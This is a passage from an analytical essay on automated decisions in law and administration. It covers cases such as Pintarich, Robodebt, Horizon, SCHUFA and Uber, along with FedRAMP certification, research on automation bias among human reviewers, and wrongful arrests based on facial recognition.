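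Kerr's view also has an awkward consequence, because a faulty template sent to 200,000 taxpayers could produce 200,000 decisions. But a mistaken decision is not necessarily permanent. The tax office could have argued that the letter contained a decision with a legal flaw so serious that the office was entitled to make it again, but its lawyers chose not to. That argument would have let the court examine the mistake openly, and it fits better with the idea that a binding determination stands until someone changes it through a recognised procedure. Kerr has the better answer to whether a decision existed, and the majority's concern about the criteria bears on whether that decision was valid.

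The case did not settle whether Pintarich could have enforced the office's letter as a contract or a promise. He raised those arguments only on appeal, and the court refused to hear them.

### Later cases and new statutes

In October 2018 the High Court declined to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, calls this a missed opportunity and disputes the majority's view that such errors would be rare, citing 29 legislative provisions that already let computers make decisions. That figure is evidence that automated decisions were common, but not of how often letters misstate what an officer intended.

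The Full Federal Court put more weight on outward appearances in *eSafety Commissioner v Baumgarten* (2026). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, had sent the social media platform X a "complaint notification" about a post, and X blocked the post in Australia. eSafety said the message was informal and involved no legal decision. According to the law firm Moray & Agnew's *Actions speak louder than intent*, the court held that whether an act is a decision depends largely on its objective character, and that the official's intention is relevant but not decisive. A tribunal had therefore been entitled to treat the message as a formal removal notice and review it. After the tribunal's ruling, eSafety changed its template to make clearer that such messages are not legal notices.

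*Baumgarten* did not overrule *Pintarich*. Moray & Agnew report that only Justice Horan discussed the earlier case in substance, and that he distinguished it because Pintarich had not used any right of review in the tribunal and a different statute applied. The two cases are perhaps consistent if an official-looking message is enough to let someone challenge an agency but not always enough to bind the agency. A person harmed by a mistaken letter would then be better protected than one who relied on a favourable letter.

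Parliament dealt with the missing mental process for one agency in August 2026, when it passed the *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act* (2026), which covers the scheme that pays for disability support. According to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026), the chief executive may arrange for a program to act under specified provisions, even where a provision requires discretion or a "state of mind". The program's action counts legally as the chief executive's own.

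For example, the agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is satisfied that it meets certain requirements, including a deadline. A program can compare two dates, but it cannot be satisfied that a requirement is met. Before automating that step, the chief executive must specify in a published document the objective circumstances in which the answer will always be the same. The chief executive therefore exercises judgement once, in advance, and cases that need individual judgement are supposed to go to a person. Commenting on the bill as introduced, Brennan and colleagues said that, to their knowledge, this express authority to automate discretionary decisions was unprecedented in Australian law. They recommended that discretion generally stay with people unless automating it clearly benefits the person affected.

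If the program gets a decision wrong, the chief executive may substitute a correct one and backdate it to the day of the original. The department presents this as a safeguard for participants, but the power as described could also be used to reverse a mistake that favoured a participant. That would resemble what happened to Pintarich, except that the first decision would count as a decision in law and participants would keep their existing rights of review.

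The statute also protects automated decisions from some procedural failures. A decision remains valid even if the chief executive has not taken all reasonable steps to ensure that the program acts lawfully. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing explains that a decision also remains valid if the notice does not mention that a computer made it. The department says this is because thousands of decisions a day would otherwise be uncertain, and that people can still ask a court to review them.

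The chief executive may not delegate the automation powers, which appear to include the power to substitute a correct decision. This makes one identifiable office responsible, but the agency processes more than 660,000 claims a day. If computers handled half of them and got one in 10,000 wrong, the chief executive would have to personally correct 33 mistakes a day, apart from any that participants took to review. Brennan and colleagues had asked parliament to let other officers make these corrections.

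The new provisions do not cover tax, so a taxpayer who received a letter like Pintarich's today could not rely on them. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), introduced in September, would create a mandatory framework for automated decisions across the federal government.

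## How much weight an indicator is given, from evidence to decision

The flag on the €80 dinner binds nobody by itself, but the company's procedures can give it a lot of or very little influence over the compliance officer's finding. Such procedures differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof, which determines who loses when nobody can establish what happened.

Suppose the company has lost the hospitality record, so the flag is the only remaining evidence of the €80, and the employee says the dinner cost €30. The table shows five levels of weight the company could give the flag.

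| Weight of the flag | Who has to prove what | Result for the employee |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to look | The company must prove a breach from other evidence | No breach, because there is no other evidence |
| Evidence to weigh with other evidence | The company must prove a breach, and the flag counts towards the proof | Depends on whether the officer finds the flag or the employee more convincing |
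| A rebuttable presumption | The employee must disprove the breach | Breach, unless the employee can produce something like the supplier's card statement |
| A conclusive presumption | Nobody may dispute the breach, but the officer still chooses the sanction | Breach, even if the card statement shows €30 |
| The decision itself | Nobody has to prove anything before the warning takes effect | A warning on file, which the employee can only try to have removed |

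A presumption is a rule that something counts as true without proof. Evidence can overturn a rebuttable presumption but not a conclusive one. South Africa's rule that the bank check overrode the government databases came close to a conclusive presumption about an applicant's income.

Rebuttable presumptions also differ in how much evidence is needed to displace them. Some require a person to prove the opposite, while others require only enough evidence to raise a doubt, after which the other side has to prove its case as usual. A menu with no main course above €12 would raise a doubt about the €80 without proving that the dinner cost €30.

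A presumption can be sensible, as when an employer rejects expense claims without receipts and so places the burden of proof on the person who made the purchase. But if a presumption rests on an imprecise check, most of the resulting findings can be wrong even when nearly everyone who was wrongly flagged rebuts it. In the earlier example of 100,000 expense claims, the check correctly flagged 450 claims and wrongly flagged 4,975. Suppose each flag led to a finding of breach unless the employee disproved it, and nine out of ten wrongly flagged employees did so. About 498 would still fail, so even if no guilty employee escaped, more than half of the 948 findings would be wrong. For fewer than one finding in 20 to be wrong, about 99.5% of the wrongly flagged employees would have to clear themselves.

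### Robodebt's averaged incomes

Australia's welfare agency used a presumption of this kind in its Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The agency compared the fortnightly income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in the tax office's records. If the figures did not match, it asked the person to explain. When someone did not reply or could not supply payslips, the system spread the annual income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

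Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the second half. Their annual income was A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 over 26 fortnights. They had truthfully reported earning nothing while on benefits, but the average made it look as if they had hidden A$13,000. The underlying data were correct. The error came from using an annual average as a proxy for fortnightly income, which determined how much benefit a person could receive.

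The average would have been harmless if it had only prompted an official to ask the employer when the person had worked. Instead, the scheme left the person to find this out, which might require payslips from years earlier or from a business that had since closed. The agency was usually better placed to find out because it could legally require employers to provide information.

The agency's procedures treated silence or missing payslips as confirmation of the debt, and so presumed that averaged income was real income. No statute required this presumption. In a Federal Court case in November 2019, the government conceded that averaged income alone could not support the debt in dispute, and a Royal Commission found in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal. An organisation can evidently reverse the burden of proof through the design of a form and a default setting, even if nobody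 with authority over the written policy has agreed to it.

### The presumption that computers work

Since 2000, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. Previously, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made a statement in a computer-produced document inadmissible unless whoever relied on it showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing the section without replacement, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025).

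The Law Gazette reports that the Post Office wanted the change because prosecutions might fail merely for not meeting the technical requirements. The Post Office was then introducing Horizon, accounting software for its branches, and it prosecuted the subpostmasters who ran those branches when Horizon showed money missing. Between 1999 and 2015, more than 900 were convicted of theft, fraud or false accounting on evidence from Horizon, which turned out to be faulty. In the previous 11 years there were 90 convictions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions by statute in May 2024.

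The presumption is easier to displace in principle than in practice. The Ministry of Justice explains that if a defendant shows that the software may not have been working correctly, the prosecution has to prove that it was. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that the evidence needed to raise that doubt is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A subpostmaster could see that the total was wrong but could not inspect the program that produced it, so the party who knew least about the software had to find the first sign of a fault.

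Despite the presumption, prosecutors had to prove theft or false accounting, and a shortfall could have had an innocent cause, such as a miscounted till. But a court that accepted the shortfall as real had already rejected the defendant's best explanation. A presumption about one fact can therefore largely decide a case, even though prosecutors must still prove the charge.

Section 69 might not have prevented the convictions. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon worked, so it would presumably have found a witness willing to say so in court. The defence could then have questioned that witness about known faults, but this might have helped only if the witness knew about them and answered honestly. Restoring section 69 would make prosecutors vouch for their software, but defendants would still need a way to test what prosecutors say.

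The ministry's call for evidence, which closed in April 2025, proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection. Text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts would be excluded. Some limit makes practical sense, because courts hear many driving cases that depend on electronic devices. But excluding breathalyser readouts is odd, since they are machine measurements and can be wrong for reasons the driver cannot see.

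In the House of Lords in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed reinstating section 69. By March she had a narrower amendment, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. It would have required proof of reliability only where there was a real dispute. She withdrew the amendment, expecting ministers to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules and guidance for prosecutors, according to the transcript of the March debate (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

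Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, supported her. He cited a letter from the minister stating that German systems must meet formal test protocols before anyone can rely on their output, and that French law requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered. He said criminal justice in those countries had not "ground to a halt". In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer fault could argue their case without proper access to the system (Parallel Parliament).

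The bill became law in May 2026, and the presumption still applies. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026), most of which took effect in October, change the procedure for matters such as warrants and sentencing but leave the parts on hearsay and expert evidence unchanged.

### FedRAMP's certificates and the agency's decision

FedRAMP, the US government's cloud security programme, uses a presumption more deliberately. It assesses cloud services centrally so that each federal agency need not repeat the whole assessment, but the agency still decides whether to use the service. In June, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which opened a new certification route, called 20x, to cloud providers generally.

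The 20x route relies on Key Security Indicators, which are short written requirements. The automated compliance indicator is the output of whatever test the provider builds for each one. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires, for example, that "logs are persistently reviewed and audited" and that providers automate the testing of changes to their service. Software can easily check whether a test ran before each change. The requirement that providers persistently review and demonstrate executive support for their security goals would be harder to check automatically, because a budget or a meeting record is only a proxy for support.

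Providers are largely expected to define and justify their own security methods, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*. This lets a provider choose a test that suits its system, but it also lets the company under assessment choose the proxy. An independent assessor can catch a weak test by examining how it works. In a pilot from November 2025 to March 2026 with 14 qualifying submissions, FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when providers clearly defined what counted as a failure and assessors reviewed the tests' code. But assessors were unsure how deep and broad the testing had to be, so two services could report the same pass after quite different tests.

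A provider that satisfies the rules receives a certification in one of four classes, A to D. FedRAMP used to call this an "authorization". According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), it changed the word to avoid confusion with an Authorization to Operate, an agency's separate approval. An agency must complete that process for any of its systems that uses a certified service. Compared with the gift rule, the test result is like the flag and the agency's authorisation like the officer's finding. The certification comes between them and carries a presumption of adequacy, meaning that agencies should accept the certified assessment as good enough to rely on.

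Under FedRAMP's rules, an agency may depart from the presumption only if its head or an authorised delegate determines that there is a "demonstrable need" to require more information or materials from a certified service than FedRAMP does, and notifies FedRAMP. Anyone at the agency may still ask for clarification. The agency must therefore justify requiring more evidence, rather than the provider having to justify the evidence it has already supplied.

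A May draft of FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026) barred agencies from imposing additional "security requirements". The June version, released shortly before the rules took effect, instead bars them from requiring additional "information or materials", but its heading is still "No Additional Security Requirements". An agency that demands stronger encryption but no more documents could argue that the new text allows this, and the provider would cite the heading in response.

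Davis Wright Tremaine reports that only the machine-readable version of FedRAMP's rules is authoritative, and that the version on its website is for reference. The machine-readable format helps agencies and providers track changes, but it doesn't resolve disputes over terms like "demonstrable need", because an agency head still has to decide whether a particular need is demonstrable.

Only parts of the agency's decision remain independent. The agency knows what data it will store, how it will configure the service and how much risk it can tolerate, and a general certification cannot settle any of these. A service with excellent logging may still be a poor place to keep the names of informants, and the agency can refuse to store them there.

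The agency has less independence in judging whether the provider's tests were good enough. Its officials work mainly from the material that FedRAMP has already accepted, and they need a senior colleague's approval to demand more, but not to accept what is there. This restriction is reasonable because it spares providers dozens of separate reviews, provided that agencies do sometimes ask for more. The best evidence would be how often they refuse a certified service or attach conditions to its use. The rules require agencies to notify FedRAMP when they authorise a service, ask for additional material or have concerns serious enough to threaten an existing authorisation. They do not require agencies to report that they refused a service at the outset, so data on refusals may be hard to collect.

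### SCHUFA and the score that counted as a decision

European law has had to determine when a company that produces scores can no longer truthfully say that its customers make the decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

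The leading case is the EU Court of Justice's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates the probability that a consumer will repay a loan and sends the score to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and broadly how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose which factors it had used or how it weighted them. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

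The court asked whether calculating the score met the three conditions in Article 22. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. On the third condition, a significant effect on the person, the court relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. It concluded that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a "determining role" in whether a person gets credit.

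The court also considered what would happen if only the lender's refusal counted as an automated decision. OQ would have no right to have SCHUFA explain the score, and the lender would generally be unable to explain it because it did not have the information.

The court applied "solely automated" to SCHUFA's calculation of the score and then looked at how strongly lenders relied on the result. If a low score almost always leads to a refusal, having a lender's employee sign each refusal therefore doesn't appear to take the score outside Article 22.

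The judgment does not ban credit scoring. SCHUFA can still rely on an exception, and the CJEU left the German court to examine whether national law provided one. The judgment also gives no figure for how often a bank must follow a score for the ruling to apply. The ruling covers cases where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, but the court's reasoning also refers to a determining role. A lender could draw strongly on a score that did not quite determine the outcome.

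Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that the same credit score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion and mere evidence when another considers it alongside other factors. This creates a practical difficulty because the credit agency has to inform people about automated decisions before it processes their data, so it would need to know in advance how each of its customers will use the score. The article suggests treating all credit agency scores as decisions, and points to US law, which requires credit agencies to disclose scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how the scores are used.

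That solution would be simpler to apply, but it would treat a score that a lender ignores as though it had decided the application. It would be better to give people the right to an explanation in every case and apply the stricter rules on decisions only to scores that determine outcomes. A credit agency could also require lenders, by contract, to report how they use its scores, which would make it easier to know in advance how a score will be used.

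### A rejection within a minute

In September 2025, the Austrian data protection authority applied the SCHUFA ruling to KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency. A consumer had applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft, which confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. According to the privacy blog datenschutz notizen, the authority reconstructed the process and found that no person had been involved in the rejection. KSV1870's score was a decisive criterion, so the authority held that the agency itself had made an automated decision.

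None of the exceptions applied to KSV1870, because it had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised the decision and the consumer had not explicitly consented. The authority prohibited it from processing that consumer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions without consent. The energy supplier had also made an automated decision, but the authority accepted that this decision was necessary for entering into a contract and reprimanded the supplier only for failing to explain its process.

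The two rulings fit together awkwardly because the supplier may automate its decision, but the credit agency needs the consumer's consent to produce the score on which that decision depends. The supplier will probably have to ask applicants for consent on the agency's behalf, assess them in another way or have someone consider the score with other evidence. If every energy supplier asks for consent on its application form, consumers may not have much choice.

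### Uber's automatic deactivations

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, following a complaint made in France in 2020 by the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French data protection authority, CNIL, the fine concerned temporary deactivations of drivers' accounts for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent deactivations for low customer ratings. The Dutch authority found no human intervention in these decisions. Drivers could not earn money from rides while their accounts were deactivated.

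Uber disputes the findings and is appealing. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber says its policies include human review and let drivers challenge suspensions. Uber also disputes the authority's account of the facts, saying that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation, whereas the case covers events from 2018 to 2022 and includes suspensions for suspected fraud.

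The argument about brief suspensions has some merit. If a driver is accepting trips without intending to complete them, waiting for a person to investigate could leave more customers stranded. A bank faces a similar problem with a stolen card. But the driver loses income as soon as the suspension begins, and a review two days later does not restore the lost work time. The suspension is therefore a decision with its own consequences, even if its purpose is to allow time for a second decision. The exceptions in Article 22 are meant to answer the separate question of whether an emergency justifies automating it.

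### Testing what the indicator changes

The Uber and KSV1870 cases were relatively easy to classify, because the authorities found that nobody had intervened. Cases where a person signs the outcome are harder. An organisation's description of its own process is weak evidence, since SCHUFA's customers could all have said that the score was one factor among several. A better test is whether the outcome would have been different if the indicator had been the opposite and nothing else had changed.

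The finding that banks refused almost everyone with a low score doesn't quite show how much weight they gave the scores. The banks may have followed the scores, or they may have refused the same applicants because their own records showed low incomes and large debts. Suppose two lenders each refuse 950 of 1,000 applications with low scores. Each lender's staff then judge copies of the same applications, with the low scores changed to good ones.

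| | Lender A | Lender B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals with the low score | 950 | 950 |
| Refusals with a good score | 900 | 100 |
| Outcomes that depended on the score | 50 (5%) | 850 (85%) |

The table assumes that nobody is refused because of a good score. Both lenders refuse 95% of low-scoring applicants, but the score determines few outcomes at Lender A and most at Lender B. A regulator that saw only the 95% refusal rate might classify the score as a decision in both cases under the SCHUFA ruling. With the comparison, Lender A would have a good argument that its score was not a decision.

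A lender could run this comparison on closed files, so that altered scores don't harm real applicants, and not tell its staff which files it has changed. It should also change some good scores to bad ones, because an indicator can have different effects in each direction. For example, a low risk score can guarantee payment of a benefit while a high one leads to a human review.

The test is whether an officer who has the bill, the guest list and the employee's explanation would reach the same finding if the indicator had shown a pass instead of a flag. The comparison has to begin after someone has opened the file, because otherwise every tip-off would count as a decision. Without the flag, nobody would have investigated the €80 dinner, so the flag affected the employee even if the officer gave it no weight in the finding.

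An indicator can change an outcome without replacing the decision-maker. In a close case, any relevant piece of evidence can decide the outcome, so an officer who weighs a flag properly will sometimes find a breach because of it. The most informative files are those where the other evidence clearly contradicts the flag. If the bill shows €30, the supplier confirms that amount and the officer still finds a breach because the software flagged the dinner, the flag is being treated as a conclusive presumption, even if the company's handbook calls it something else.

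Credit scores often contain information that the lender has no other way to obtain. A conscientious loan officer who knows nothing else about an applicant's debts may therefore follow the score every time, and reading the file more carefully won't help. To give the score less weight, the officer would need other evidence about the debts or an explanation of how the agency calculated the score.

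## Whether human reviewers correct automated indicators

Organisations often respond to doubts about an indicator by promising that a person will review its output. Review helps only if the reviewer notices when the output is wrong. Researchers have tested this with doctors, child-welfare staff, army cadets and thousands of people hired online, and the results vary widely between settings.

### Over-reliance, aversion and prejudice

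Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. An officer who issues a warning because the software reports an €80 dinner, although the bill in the file shows €30, makes an error of commission. Ignoring a suspicious dinner because the software did not flag it is an error of omission.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to trust one's own judgement over a machine's output, even when the machine has the better record. Selective adherence means following the output when it fits a prejudice. An officer might accept every flag on colleagues from one country and look for innocent explanations when anyone else is flagged.

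An ordinary case file records only the flag and the finding, so it doesn't show why an officer upheld a wrong flag. The officer may have deferred to the software or misread the bill independently. To find out which, a researcher needs the correct answer and the officer's opinion from both before and after the officer saw the output.

| First judgement | Machine's output | Final judgement | What it suggests |
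|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Algorithm aversion |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer resisted an error |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The machine corrected the reviewer |

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology, describes the first row as a measure of automation bias separate from other mistakes. Selective adherence would appear as a difference in these rates between groups of people under review. To learn whether it matters that the advice comes from a machine, researchers must also give some reviewers the same advice from a human.

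In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 demographically similar members of the public in nine countries. Participants identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than the public. This may be because West Point teaches its students about AI, but people who choose a military career may also differ from the public in other ways.

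### A faulty child-welfare score

In early experiments in the Netherlands, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people a prediction about a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Participants were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. In a second experiment, they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Dutch civil servants in a later experiment did not show this selective adherence. That experiment took place soon after a national scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits, which may have made them more careful.

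Some of the best evidence from a working office comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016, the county began giving staff on its child-welfare hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which reports to investigate. The fault made some inputs wrong, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and analysed decisions on 11,802 reports.

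Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. The county then provided services in more than half of the investigated cases in the first group and 15% of those in the second. Staff had evidently found signs of risk that the displayed score did not reflect.

Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. The software labelled the reports it scored as riskiest "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled by mistake. They would have investigated some of those families anyway, since they investigated about 45% of reports overall. De-Arteaga and colleagues defined a mistake as a departure from the score the model should have displayed, which could itself be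 wrong about the child.

### Reviewers working with AI suggestions

Experiments with doctors are less encouraging. In one by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

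| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of the second group wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures measure how much radiologists defer to what they think is AI advice and can't predict error rates in a hospital.

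*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second. Both groups had AI advice, so the difference combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of the help correct advice would have given. A third group without AI would have separated these two effects.

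In a trial in ordinary practice, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assistance with those of doctors who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that the assisted doctors did not copy the chatbot's output wholesale. But the comparison can't show whether they would have caught an error in that output.

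In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used a task closer to compliance work. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each screen showed the original table and written rules about which figures counted. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to apply the rules. A grant officer who caught errors at similar rates would usually notice a deposit from the wrong month but often miss that money for a funeral isn't income.

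The experiment had no comparison group working without AI suggestions, so the 31% may partly reflect difficult rules rather than deference to the AI. Either way, the result is worrying for an organisation that relies on reviewers to uphold its written policy.

### Effort, time and explanations

Beck and colleagues required half the participants to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. Those participants rejected fewer figures, including fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. An organisation that makes officers justify overrides but not approvals gives them a similar incentive to agree.

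In *Bias in the Loop*, offering a bonus of £0.75 to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. In other experiments, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that participants with money at stake overrode AI advice more often and gave more correct answers. The £0.75 bonus may have been too small or too hard to win. Some participants may also not have understood the rules, which a bonus can't fix.

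The evidence on time pressure and multitasking is mixed. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias also occurs when people have only one task, and the effect of time pressure may depend on the work. Participants who spent longer on the emissions tables missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. Since they chose their own pace, this doesn't show that giving everyone more time would help.

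Explaining an AI's answers can help or harm the people reviewing them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested explanations on questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. When the AI's answer was wrong, participants who saw only the answer recovered from the error 27.5% of the time, compared with 47.5% for those who also saw a language model's explanation. Overall, participants scored 48.5% without explanations and 72.5% with them. The published rates imply that the AI was right on 60% of the questions, so participants without explanations would have scored higher by copying all its answers.

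*Is That Clear?* (2026) summarises other research that found explanations can make people accept more advice, whether it is right or wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) notes one way to reconcile these findings, which is that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An officer can check "the supplier paid €80 on 3 May" against the bill in seconds. The explanation "this dinner resembles earlier breaches" sounds like a reason but gives the officer nothing to look up.

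### What a 98% agreement rate can hide

Few offices run experiments on their staff. They are more likely to count how often reviewers agree with the software, but agreement would tend to be high whether the indicator is accurate or the reviewer is inattentive. Suppose an indicator assesses 1,000 cases and gets 980 right, and two officers each review all of them.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
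| Agrees with a correct output | 980 | 960 |
| Overrides a correct output | 0 | 20 |
| Agrees with a wrong output | 0 | 20 |
| Overrides a wrong output | 20 | 0 |
| Agreement rate | 98% | 98% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 0 | 40 |

Officer A catches every error, while Officer B catches none and cancels 20 correct flags on personal friends, so Officer B's review doubles the number of wrong decisions from 20 to 40.

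A low rate is ambiguous too. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes a randomised trial of a risk tool for defendants awaiting trial. Judges followed the tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and access to it had no detectable effect. In a separate study of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm. Those who did worse were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which did not strongly predict misconduct.

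An organisation can distinguish the two officers by inserting cases whose correct answers it already knows. If it gives each officer ten cases with wrong outputs, A will override all ten and B none. An officer who normally catches half of all errors would miss ten in a row only once in 1,024 tests. About 500 ordinary cases would be needed to produce ten errors naturally, and nobody would know which ten they were. The test must also include correct outputs, because otherwise an officer who overrides everything would get a perfect score.

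Testing reviewers only on typing mistakes would make most of them look good, judging by the results on emissions tables. Errors should be about as rare in the test as in real work. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who labelled images missed a larger share of the true cases when these were rarer. In one experiment, a tenth of the images were true cases. Individuals missed more than half of these cases, and combining several people's answers didn't help. In the earlier example of expense claims, only 8.3% of the flags were real breaches, so a reviewer who dismisses flags all day may begin to dismiss the real ones.

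A company can test reviewers against known answers only where people agree on what the policy requires. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) gives the example of hiring, where a reviewer has to consider discrimination law as well as the software supplier's statistical measure of fairness. If the right outcome is disputed, it is hard to prove that the software improperly influenced the reviewer. A company could test its officers on the €500 watch but not on the raffle prize, because people disagree about how the policy applies to the prize.

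Reviewers' confidence is a poor substitute for such tests. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who supervised AI agents often remained highly confident after missing a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects when a visible failure came immediately before the task with the defect, but only 1 of 11 when there was one successful task in between. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an occasional visible failure won't keep reviewers alert for long.

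### Facial recognition as an "investigative lead"

American police departments often describe a facial recognition match as an investigative lead, which should at most prompt officers to look for other evidence. According to the ACLU of Minnesota, Detroit's September 2019 policy stated that a match was not a positive identification and that officers had to investigate further. In 2020, Detroit police handcuffed Robert Williams in front of his family after the software wrongly matched him to a theft suspect.

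ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance* attributes at least seven wrongful arrests to photo lineups that police arranged immediately after a facial recognition match. If the match is wrong, the witness is likely to repeat the mistake, because the software selected that person for looking like the suspect and the other faces in the lineup may be less similar. Police may then treat the witness's choice as corroboration of the match.

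In 2023 Detroit police held Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for 11 hours on accusations of robbery and carjacking. Biometric Update's *Detroit police change facial recognition procedure as falsely accused woman sues* reports that the police chief blamed the handling of the lineup and said the software had done what it was designed to do.

Police in Florida arrested a man named Dillon over an incident in a town more than 300 miles from his home. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the investigating officer treated Dillon's appearance on a list of possible facial recognition matches as a near-certain identification and omitted evidence in his favour from the warrant application. A restaurant employee had also picked Dillon's photo from a lineup. The police dispute that the match was their only evidence, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial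 recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*.

Sometimes the only further step after an automated match was an officer comparing two pictures. Maryland authorities jailed Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma for months although she had never been to Maryland, according to a letter from the ACLU (2026), which represents her. In Britain, police held Alvi Choudhury for almost ten hours after officers who reviewed a match overlooked clear differences between him and the wanted man. His solicitor, Gould (2026), writes in *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* that the officers who came to interview him quickly agreed he wasn't the suspect.

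These cases show that the label doesn't reliably prevent officers from arresting someone based on little more than a match. They can't show how often this happens, because there is no public count of the matches that officers investigated and correctly rejected.

Some police departments responded by repeating that officers need further evidence to make an arrest. A deputy chief in Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, gave commanders this reminder in January 2023, after a wrongful arrest linked to a facial recognition error. The case later settled for $200,000 without an admission of fault, according to Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error*.

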